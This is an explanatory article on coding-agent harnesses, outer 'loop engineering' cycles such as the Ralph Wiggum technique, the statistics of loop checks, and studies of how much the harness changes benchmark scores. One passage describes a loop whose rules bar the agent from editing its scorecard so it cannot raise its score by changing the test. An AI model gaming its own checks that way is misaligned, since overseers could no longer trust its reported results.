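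The systems differ greatly in size. Codex grew from 621,000 lines of code in April 2026 to about 1.12 million in July, while mini-swe-agent has about 5,000 lines in total. Much of the difference has little to do with solving tasks. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code consists of its terminal, web and desktop apps and the toolkit for connecting other programs. Large harnesses don't always have their own sandbox. Hermes and OpenCode, which the researchers added after April, have none, although they are similar in size to the two largest systems in the April study. Those two were the only ones with sandboxes for all three major operating systems, which had suggested that large harnesses eventually include one.

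Descriptions this detailed go out of date quickly. Barbaste and colleagues had to revise three of their April conclusions substantially by July. Their account of Claude Code is older than the rest because it relies on a copy of the source code that circulated in March.

### What was new in February 2026

Much of harness engineering, including tool design, informative errors, context management and automatic checking, was in use two years before it had that name. SWE-agent, a coding agent that Princeton researchers released in 2024, had all four. It was built on the idea that a model needs an interface designed for it, just as people need a good editor, and the researchers called this an agent-computer interface. Its file viewer showed about 100 lines at a time so that a long file could not fill the context. Its search commands returned short lists. Its editing command ran a linter on every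 change, rejected any that left the code with a syntax error, and reported the error to the model.

Hashimoto and Lopopolo, by contrast, used finished agents and improved the results by changing their own projects. Hashimoto says that each line in one project's AGENTS.md addresses a specific mistake an agent made, and that the file almost completely resolved those mistakes.

Lopopolo's team took the same approach much further. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex for five months and merged about 1,500 changes, producing a repository of around a million lines. At first they put all their guidance in one large AGENTS.md, but it took up context needed for the task, went out of date and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents, and set up automatic checks that those documents are current and linked to each other.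 They also divided each area of the product into fixed layers, and custom linters reject code that depends on a layer in the wrong direction. Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave that job to agents that run on a schedule.

Linters, layered designs and documentation are old, and Böckeler notes that teams already have plenty of tools for keeping code maintainable. The timing and the reasons for using them are new. Lopopolo says that companies usually put off such a strict layered design until they have hundreds of engineers, but agents need it from the start. Hashimoto's rule is also more demanding than ordinary debugging, because the developer has to fix the cause of the agent's mistake as well as the faulty code.

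The evidence that this works comes from the people who did it. Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand, but no second team built it by hand for comparison. Böckeler points out that OpenAI has an interest in the result and says the article has too little about checking that the product behaves correctly. The second criticism is a little harsh, since Lopopolo describes Codex reproducing bugs and testing its fixes in the running product. But the article gives no figures on defects, so readers cannot judge how well those checks worked.

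### Does the disagreement do any harm?

Confusion over the word "harness" could lose a buyer money. A company that reads Lopopolo's article and then buys Codex gets the harness that Chen describes (the loop, the tools, the sandbox and the login), but not the documents, linters and layers that fill most of the article. Lopopolo warns that the agent's ability to take a feature from request to finished change depends heavily on that particular repository, and that others shouldn't expect it without similar investment. A buyer who takes "harness" to mean the product could budget for a subscription and overlook the larger cost of months of engineering. A team may also make the opposite mistake, blaming its agent's harness and switching products when it lacks a decent set of tests.

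How researchers define "harness" affects which experiments they group together. The studies of AGENTS.md files varied the harness in Lopopolo's sense, but under a narrow definition they varied only the context. A review that averages "harness effects" could therefore reach a different answer depending on whether its definition includes those studies. The older meaning also causes confusion, because a paper that reports using "the SWE-bench harness" identifies the program that graded the agent but not the one that ran it. The confusion is common enough that a contributor to the Hugging Face glossary heard many explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and couldn't see why they didn't agree.

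Even with an agreed definition, the name and version of a harness may not identify what ran. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex downloads its instructions for each model from OpenAI's servers, so the instructions can change without a new release. Mistral Vibe gives different users different versions of its prompt as an experiment. Two researchers could therefore install the same version of either agent and test it with different instructions. To disclose the harness with every score, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose, papers will need to list its parts: the instructions the model received, the tools, the limits on the run and any files the project supplied.

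## Loop engineering

The word "loop" has two meanings in writing about agents. The inner loop is the cycle inside a single run, such as the auth.ts repair. An outer loop starts a whole run, checks its output and then either starts another or stops. "Loop engineering" referred to outer loops when the phrase spread in June 2026, though many later explanations don't clearly distinguish the two.

### The inner loop

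The inner loop goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a paper whose title combines "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier methods had a model either reason in text or choose actions, and ReAct let it do both in turn. If *A* is the set of actions open to the agent and *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent chooses from

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

Unlike an action, a piece of text can't change anything outside the model, but it joins the context and so affects the next choice. In the auth.ts run, the model might write that all three failures involve expired logins before asking to read the file. The researchers showed models this pattern with a few worked examples in the prompt.

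Why ReAct worked is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined it on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. The paper found that scores depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on the alternation of reasoning and acting or the content of the reasoning. This criticism applies to ReAct's way of writing prompts, not to the loop itself, which became standard in coding agents. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) defined an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

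### Three statements in June 2026

The statements behind the new term came within a week of each other. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a new way of working in an interview that came out on 2 June: "I don't prompt Claude anymore." Cherny explained that loops now do the prompting and work out what to do, and added: "My job is to write loops". The quotation appears in this form in a review of the practice by Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*. (Its first author also led the study that timed agents with and without AGENTS.md.)

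On 7 June Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, posted a "monthly reminder" to stop prompting coding agents and wrote, "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents." The same day, Osmani (2026) named the practice in *Loop Engineering* and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". Osmani, an engineering lead at Google Chrome, described a small system that finds work, hands it to agents, checks it, records what is done and picks the next job. He placed this "one floor above the harness". He also called himself skeptical and warned about token costs. Headlines and courses about loop engineering followed within weeks.

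The meaning soon became less clear. In August, *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) described a loop as a cycle in which an agent "repeatedly acts, tests its results and adjusts its approach" until it meets a goal. This definition also fits the auth.ts run, which had no outer loop. IBM's *What is loop engineering?* (Belcic and Stryker, 2026) also mixes the two senses. The consultancy codecentric reports that its experienced consultants spent days debating whether the term meant building guardrails, automating repetition or the whole field of autonomous agents.

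### Loops before the name

Developers were already running outer loops a year earlier. In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which in its purest form is one line for the command line:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line feeds the file PROMPT.md to Claude Code, waits for the run to end and repeats until somebody interrupts it. Each run starts with an empty context and continues from what the last one left in the project's files. A podcast with Huntley, *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, presents this as a way to manage context rot and avoid compressing the history. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls experimenting with the technique from about June 2025 and says it went viral at the end of that year.

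Willison wrote that September that designing agentic loops was "a critical new skill". He mostly meant the inner loop: a person gives one agent a goal and suitable tools and lets it work without approving each step. But his advice on when to do this applies to outer loops too. The problem should have clear success criteria and need a lot of trial and error, such as finding out which index speeds up a slow database query. Willison first noticed the skill while investigating an app that was slow to start. He let Claude Code change the app, deploy it and time it, using an account with a $5 spending limit. (The results weren't useful enough for him to describe.)

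Claude Code and Codex already had loops built in when Cherny and Steinberger spoke about them. Claude Code added a command for recurring runs in March 2026. Codex added goals with conditions that a machine can check in April, and Claude Code did the same in May.

### The parts of an outer loop

An outer loop needs more than Huntley's single line to run unattended. The table describes a hypothetical loop that repairs the auth.ts project at night.

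| Part | Purpose | In the nightly repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Starts the loop | A timer runs the tests at 2 a.m. and continues only if some fail |
| Goal | Defines "finished" | All tests pass and no test file has changed |
| Agent run | Does the work | Claude Code receives the failures and edits the code |
| Check | Compares the result with the goal | A separate program runs every test on a clean copy |
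| Record | Informs the next run | A file lists each attempted fix and why it failed |
| Budget | Limits spending | Three runs or $5, whichever comes first |
| Stopping rule | Ends the loop | Stop after a pass, when the budget is gone, or when two runs fail in the same way |

Ralph has an agent run, a goal in the prompt and a record in the project's files, but not the other parts. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) recommends that a loop also report whether it succeeded, found nothing to do, was blocked, stalled or ran out of budget. Otherwise, a loop that ran out of budget can look like one that finished.

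*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) specifies a loop in which Claude Code and Codex each tried to improve a program that works on recordings of Quran recitation. The rules allowed one idea per experiment. The agent saved the change, ran a fixed scorecard and logged the result. It kept the change if the score rose and undid it if not. It had to stop after 30 experiments or one hour, or sooner if about 15 experiments brought no improvement. The agent could not edit the scorecard or the rules, so it couldn't raise its score by changing the test.

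*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes programs that keep triggering costly actions with no effective limit. In one, whenever the model requests a web search, the program calls the model again with a longer history, and this repeats until the model stops requesting searches. According to *Loop Engineering Went Mainstream*, the study confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects.

### What the check is worth

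The check matters most, because the loop delivers whatever passes it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The check accepts every correct result and also a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the loop stops at the first result it accepts. An attempt passes if it is correct, or if it is wrong and slips through:

$$P(\text{accepted}) = p + (1-p)f$$

The chance that an accepted result is right, and the average number of attempts needed to get one, are therefore

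$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}, \qquad \text{attempts} = \frac{1}{p+(1-p)f}$$

For an agent that succeeds 40% of the time (*p* = 0.4), the results are:

| Share of wrong results accepted (*f*) | Accepted results that are right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 1 |

A check that accepts everything leaves the share of right results at 40%, the same as a single run. It also makes the loop look efficient, since every job finishes at the first attempt. Improving the check can do more than improving the agent. If *f* is 0.2, a better model with *p* = 0.5 would raise the share of right results from 77% to 83%, while halving *f* would raise it to 87%.

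With a limit on attempts, the loop can also give up without delivering a result. For *f* = 0.2 and at most three attempts, it delivers a right result 68% of the time, delivers a wrong one 21% of the time, and gives up the remaining 11%.

All of this assumes independent attempts, but real attempts often share a mistake. If the request is ambiguous, an agent may misread it the same way every time. In an extreme case, the agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and repeats the same error on each of the other 60. Even a perfect check then can't raise the success rate above 40%, and the loop uses up its whole budget on each task it fails.

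With an imperfect check, the outcome depends on whether its verdict on the same answer can vary. A test suite normally gives the same verdict on the same code. If it misses the error in 12 of the 60 tasks, the loop delivers 52 results, of which 77% are right, and retrying adds nothing. A model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. If it has a one-in-five chance of accepting the same wrong answer each time, then without a limit on retries every wrong answer eventually gets through, and only 40% of the delivered results are right, the same as with no check.

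One benchmark suggests that repeated attempts at long tasks often share mistakes. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoopsBench* that Claude Opus 4.7, running in an outer loop, solved 28 of 112 tasks in one trial and 30 at least once in three trials. If the agent had a 25% chance of solving each task in each trial, it would have solved about 65 at least once. It evidently solved much the same tasks each time. Repetition can help more when results vary. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated identical runs on a single task with a graded score and found that a few attempts were enough to pick a good result, provided that results that broke the rules were excluded first.

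The check can also make the same mistake as the agent, especially if the same model does both jobs. Osmani says the model that wrote the code is "way too nice grading its own homework", and advises having a second agent review it, with different instructions and sometimes a different model. Macedo prefers checks that need no model, such as tests and fixed rules, and found that 35 of the 50 loops in a public collection rely mainly on these. Another 11 rely on a model's judgment. These figures describe how people wrote the loops and don't show how often the checks were right.

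Sources disagree about how strict a loop's check has to be. *Loop Engineering Went Mainstream* argues that loops work well only with a deterministic check. Ronacher (2026) disagrees in *The Coming Loop*, arguing that many successful loops use a model as judge and that the signal only has to be "useful enough to drive another iteration". Ronacher, a programmer who has used a loop to translate a software library into another language, thinks the kind of output matters more. In this view, loops suit translation, performance experiments and security scans, which transform existing code or produce findings that nobody has to maintain. In code meant to last, Ronacher finds that each pass tends to add another small defense against errors, until the system looks sturdier but is harder to understand.

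The worked example supports part of each view. A 77% hit rate may be fine for a list of ideas that someone will test anyway, but it would be poor for changes that go straight into a product. Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically solve this. Developers cited by Lulla and colleagues say that nightly loops can open more changes than a team can read, and that tired reviewers become a "rubber stamp". As reviewers approve more changes without checking them, *f* in the example rises towards 1.

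### Do outer loops beat single runs?

No published study appears to compare outer loops with single runs at equal spending. Li and colleagues come closest, having run the same agents with and without an outer loop. The loop starts a fresh session on the same files and passes on the unfinished work, by default for up to three rounds. The tasks come from course projects, research code and long series of changes to open-source software, and each has parts that depend on one another.

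The outer loop raised the pass rate of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code from 17% to 25%, and that of GPT-5.5 in Codex from 14.3% to 21.4%. Every other configuration improved except one with an older Qwen model, which solved no tasks with or without the loop. But the continued runs could do more work, and Li and colleagues report token use only for those runs (an average of 6.9 million per task for Opus), so readers cannot work out how many more tokens the gains required. A single run told to keep going until it had used as many tokens might have improved as much. The headline results also come from one trial per configuration.

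The same paper compares four kinds of loop, with pass rates from 7.8% for Ralph to 24.1% for Claude's dynamic workflows, which send parts of a job to separate agents. Each kind ran with a different model, and Li and colleagues say the comparison is not controlled. The low figure for Ralph is therefore weak evidence against the technique. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) keeps the harness fixed and compares one response at each stage of a project with a response plus up to two revisions when checks fail. The version with revisions also does more work, so a gain could come from the extra work as well as from the checks.

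Reports from companies are more dramatic. A Stripe engineer says the company's internal system produces about 1,300 agent-written changes a week. Osmani says a loop at Mozilla produced 423 security fixes for the Firefox browser in one month. Lulla and colleagues know of no published study or data behind either number. Neither figure shows how many changes the same money would have bought without a loop.

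Lulla and colleagues have designed an experiment with equal time and token limits but have not yet run it. It will vary whether the agent has an explicit goal, whether it receives automatic warnings about its code, and how its questions are answered. Because the experiment covers individual agent runs, it won't settle whether restarting them from outside is worthwhile.

Researchers searched 36,487 active open-source projects for outer loops in August 2026 and confirmed them in 217, or 0.6%. Loops on developers' own machines leave no trace in such data, so the true share is probably higher. In 180 of the 217, events in the repository started most of the runs, and the job was usually an automatic review of a proposed change. A logged run doesn't always mean that an agent did anything. One project logged 6,290 runs of a loop for sorting reported problems, but none of the runs the researchers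 checked had reached the agent.

### New prompt writer or renamed scheduler?

The case for a real change rests on who decides what the agent does next. In Osmani's example, an automation starts an agent each morning to read the previous day's failed tests, open problems and recent changes, and write down what it finds. For each finding worth pursuing, one agent drafts a fix and another reviews it. Osmani wrote the procedure once, but he didn't choose that day's jobs or write the request for each fix. *Loop Engineering Went Mainstream* concedes that the scheduling is old, but says a traditional scheduler has nothing that reads the situation, acts and decides whether to continue.

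Critics call loops "a renamed cron job", after the program that has started tasks at set times on Unix computers for decades. Software teams have also long had services that run tests whenever somebody changes the code. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz collected about 210 replies from practitioners and, as Lulla and colleagues recount, found that most concrete examples were scheduled jobs or responses to events, done by a more capable worker. Pacheco, in *Loop Engineering*, sees the term as a rebranding of Huntley's technique. Macedo notes that the idea of a program that monitors, plans and acts in a cycle predates language models. Some developers also suspect that AI companies promote loops because loops use a lot of tokens, which Cherny's employer sells.

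The critics are right about many of the examples. In Ralph, a person writes every word of the prompt, and the loop only submits it again. The same goes for a fixed request that runs every morning. Macedo sensibly proposes calling something a loop only if the result of one turn changes the next action. Osmani's morning routine qualifies because the record of what was tried shapes the next day's work. An automatic review of each new change usually wouldn't qualify, though it was the most common kind of loop in the survey of open-source projects.

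Loop engineering therefore passes the distinctness test in this narrower sense, because it concerns decisions between runs, which none of the three earlier terms covers well. But harnesses are already taking over some of these decisions. Claude Code's goal feature checks a condition after each turn and continues the session if it isn't met, so the check is part of the harness's stopping rule. Max Kanat-Alexander, a software engineer whom Orosz quotes, expects the tools to take over the rest.

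On the second test, Li and colleagues measured a consistent gain from continuing the work, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of the loop's design from that of the additional effort. The third test cannot be settled until spending figures for the single runs are available. One "CI sweeper", a loop that tries to repair failed automated tests, reportedly used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of its repairs were correct.

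There is a little evidence on the fourth test. In Li and colleagues' results, the gain from the outer loop grew from 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 to 8 points with Opus 4.7, and from 1.8 points with GPT-4o to 7.1 with GPT-5.5. The outer loop still helped stronger models on these tasks, but even the best configuration failed most of them. On easier work, where a model finishes in one run, an outer loop can only start the next job.

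## How much the harness changes a model's score

Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in Pi. GPT-6 Astra did better in Pi, where it solved 38 of the same tasks, compared with 31 in OpenHands. Both results come from *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

A harness effect is the change in a result when the harness changes and the model and tasks stay the same. Moving from OpenHands to Pi lowered Claude's result by 27 percentage points and raised GPT's by 11. The effect of a harness therefore depends on the model, and a useful measure has to account for that.

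### Splitting the variance

Researchers do this by writing the score of model *m* in harness *h* as a sum:

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

Here μ is the average score over all pairs of model and harness, α is a model's average minus μ, and β is the same difference for a harness. The remainder, γ, is the interaction, which is positive when a model scores higher with a harness than their averages predict.

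The four results above average 31 tasks. GPT's average is 3.5 tasks higher and Claude's 3.5 lower, while OpenHands is 2.5 above the average and Pi 2.5 below. On that basis Claude should have solved 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks in OpenHands. It solved 36, so the interaction is +6, and for the other three pairs it is also 6 in size. If every model runs in every harness, the squares of the parts, averaged over all pairs, add up to the variance of the scores:

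$$\underbrace{54.5}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{12.25}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{6.25}_{\text{harness}} + \underbrace{36}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction between model and harness accounts for about two-thirds of the variance here, the model alone for 22% and the harness alone for 11%. Which of these two harnesses is better depends on which model runs in it.

Separating chance from the interaction between model and harness requires running each pair more than once, which is why Wang and colleagues ran each one three times in their medical study. Chance can have a large effect when there are few tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved a model's score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 26.7 points, or four tasks. But when the researchers reran one pair with nothing changed, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference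 of two tasks.

### Studies that found large effects

Zhang and colleagues make the boldest claim, that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of comparable strength. To test this, they ran three models in three harnesses of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one compressed the history, shortened the tool descriptions and returned clearer errors. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state.

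| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

They calculated the variance of each model's scores across harnesses, which averaged 18.48 squared points, and the variance of each harness's scores across models, which averaged 2.37, for a ratio of 7.8. Wang and colleagues later proved that both averages include the interaction, so the ratio doesn't separate the three parts. The formula above does, and for this table the harness accounts for 88%, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

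Zhang and colleagues also counted ranking reversals, in which one model beats another under one harness and loses to it under a different one. They compared three pairs of models across three pairs of harnesses and found reversals in six of the nine combinations. These reversals are weak evidence because the gaps between models are small. GLM led Kimi by half a point in the minimal harness, which amounts to one task in one of the two runs. Repeat runs agreed to within a point everywhere, but they used the same 100 tasks, and another 100 might favor a different model. If two models get different results on 20 of 100 tasks, the gap between them has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and no gap between models in the table exceeds 5. Chance is less likely to explain the harness effects, since going from the minimal harness to the full one added 8.5 points for two models and 13 for the third.

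For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the hypotheses and method before collecting data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three harnesses: a plain ReAct loop, a version in which the model also acts as planner and reviewer, and one that writes a complete plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the planner and reviewer.

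The 28-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because the plain loop also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor. The figure also leaves out runs that hit a software fault in handling one of Anthropic's error messages, which caused most of the 348 unfinished runs out of 6,255 planned. Counting every unfinished run as a failure halves the gap to 14 points. Leaving out the runs with the fault may overstate the gap, since the fault arose after the software had removed old web addresses from the history, which suggests that those runs were long and perhaps that their questions were harder.

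Starace's two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them avoids the first problem. Opus scored 84% and 82% in them, so nearly all of its 28-point gap depends on the comparison with mismatched tools. Other models' scores still differed a lot between the two. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46% with the planner and reviewer but only 23% with the plan written in advance, even with unfinished runs counted as failures. The same change raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the harder questions from 75% to 86%, with no runs missing. These results are better evidence than the headline number, and they again show that a harness can help one model and hurt another.

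Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% when both the harness and the grading changed. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, the model scored 78% in Claude Code under the old grading. So 36 points of the rise came with the change of harness, and the other 17 came from corrections to the grading and tasks.

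The team had built its own harness, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. In CORE-Agent, the older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by 51% to 42%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower than in CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score. Half a task is far too small a difference to explain this reversal in ranking. The team doesn't know the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one.

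CORE-Bench is one of nine benchmarks on the same team's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models and compares harnesses built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose harness. The specialized harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues report from HAL's data that, on the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% in the general harness and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. These numbers show how much scores can drop in a harness that wasn't designed for the job, but not how much two good coding harnesses would differ. On web tasks, where both harnesses were specialized, Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

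Li, Zhou and colleagues used harnesses that developers actually choose between, mostly with their default settings. They ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT. The pass rates on Terminal-Bench 4 were:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Vendor's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
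| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | not tested |

Claude leads GPT by 7.94 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.16 in Pi. Its lead in OpenHands is five tasks, and each task counts only once, so a rerun might remove it. Its deficit in Pi is 19 tasks, which is much harder to explain by luck. A vendor's own harness isn't reliably the best for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on the other two benchmarks, but Codex never did so for GPT.

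For four of the five models, the best harness varied by benchmark. The exception, Kimi, scored highest in openJiuwen on all three, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. However, openJiuwen is a framework rather than a finished agent, so the researchers assembled the coding agent themselves. On two of the benchmarks, including this one, their agent showed the model how much time was left.

Two other studies found similar gaps. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks in ten languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 out of 100 in Claude Code and 69.8 in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores varied by less than a point across four harnesses. These scores are the best of three runs for each combination of model and harness, so they overstate typical performance. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving the model HY4 to another harness added 11.0 points, while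 changing the model but not the harness added 5.1 points in one comparison and 6.0 in another.

### Studies that found small effects

METR, a research organization, measures an agent's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person needs for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. It normally uses two harnesses of its own, a ReAct loop and Triframe, which has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them and carry out the best. Readers often suspected that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, so METR tested both in February 2026.

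In METR's tests, Claude Code did not outperform ReAct with Opus 4.5, and Codex did not outperform Triframe with GPT-5. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

The test may have been a little unfair to the commercial products. People usually use them interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also used the general GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex. Still, the result shows that a polished commercial harness doesn't always bring a large gain.

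Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 faulty tasks in a 731-task coding benchmark, leaving 642. They then ran three models on these tasks in three harnesses, mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Only the score of Inkling, the weakest model, varied much, from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode. The harness accounted for 0.29% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, the model for 2.65% and the task for 31.7%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run.

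Other coding studies fall between these extremes. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared seven models in three harnesses. On a set of hard tasks, each harness came first with at least one model, but none was better on average. On another set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-swe-agent was within 2 points. A buyer who concluded from these averages that the harness hardly matters could still pick a poor one for a particular model.

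### Why the answers differ

Zhang and colleagues attribute 88% of the variance to the harness, while Dan and colleagues attribute only 0.29% to it. Much of this difference comes from the unit of measurement. Zhang and colleagues compare averages over 100 tasks, which removes most of the variation between tasks and between runs. Dan and colleagues analyze single pass-or-fail outcomes, which vary greatly even when the harness stays the same.

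Suppose one harness solves 45% of tasks and another 55%. Each lies 5 points from the average, so the harness variance is 25 squared points. A single outcome, scored 0 or 100, has a variance of 2,500. The harness explains 1% of the variance in single outcomes, even though a 10-point gap would matter to anyone choosing between the two. Calculating both studies' results both ways gives a fairer comparison:

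| Study and unit | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, averages | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Dan and colleagues, averages | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Zhang and colleagues, single outcomes | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Dan and colleagues, single outcomes | 2.65% | 0.29% | 0.36% |

The two studies still disagree, mostly because they tested different models. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were nearly equal (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and models chosen that way will show little variance between them. If Kimi had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the harness effects would be the same, but the ratio of harness variance to model variance would fall from 7.8 to about 0.2. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which is clearly weaker than their other two models.

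In the Terminal-Bench 4 results, the share of variance due to the harness depends heavily on which models are compared. Across all five models and the four shared harnesses, the model accounts for 88% of the variance in average scores, the harness for 2% and the interaction between the two for 10%. With only Claude and GLM, whose averages are nearly equal, the model's share falls to 1% and the harness's rises to 68%.

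The measured effect also depends on which harnesses are compared. Zhang and colleagues included a minimal harness that had long tool descriptions, returned raw errors and let an agent submit an empty change. Few developers would choose it. Excluding it lowers their ratio from 7.8 to 3.3, so it explains only part of the result. All three harnesses in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 study were working products.

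High scores also leave little room for a harness to help, since a model at 96% can gain at most 4 points. On the 51 hardest tasks in V2, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points instead of 7.5. But the model still accounts for about 88% of the variance in average scores on those tasks, so the ceiling makes the harness effect look smaller but doesn't explain why scores vary more between models than between harnesses.

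Public leaderboards are hard to use for this question because most models appear in just one harness. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analyzed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and attributed 53% of the differences in score to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to their interaction. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness, so the two effects often couldn't be separated. Among the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped, the shares were 81% for the model, 14% for the harness and 5% for the interaction. The interval for the harness share ran from 2% to 39%. Only 2 of 15 comparisons in this subset reversed the order of two models, compared with 6 of 9 in Zhang and colleagues' grid. Models improved a great deal over the period the full leaderboard covers, October 2023 to September 2026, so a large model share is to be expected.

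Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models, so these results don't refute it, though the limit makes the claim less surprising. A team choosing between two models with similar leaderboard scores may gain more from testing harnesses, while a team using a much weaker model should probably change the model first.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline harness. METR and the CORE-Bench team both tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. METR found no gain over a general loop that already suited the model, while the CORE-Bench team found a gain of 36 points over an older harness full of detailed instructions. A harness effect is always a difference between two harnesses on particular tasks, so neither result measures the effect of Claude Code alone.

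### What the run logs show

Li, Zhou and colleagues read the logs of matched runs to find out why the same model did well in one harness and badly in another. In ten pairs of runs from OpenHands and Pi, they found 192 points where something failed and the agent could respond. The model started the response itself at 180 of them. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use.

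In one task, Kimi had to move a text box in an image. It ran the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked a closing command, so GIMP kept waiting for input. Pi's shell has no default time limit and Kimi hadn't set one. The command never returned, so Kimi received no further input and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but there the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out that the script never quit GIMP, checked the image and passed in 11 minutes. Kimi was partly lucky, because the stuck command had already written the file.

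Across two benchmarks, 34 runs in Pi ended in a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra avoids much of this risk because it sets its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in Pi. This helps explain how the lack of a default time limit can hurt one model and barely affect another.

OpenHands guards against repetition by ending a run after several identical failed actions. This stopped 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi had kept sending an edit request without the text to be inserted. In one case, Kimi had finished designing a solution but sent the same faulty request four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. Ending a hopeless run saves money, but a warning that the text was missing might have let Kimi complete the task.

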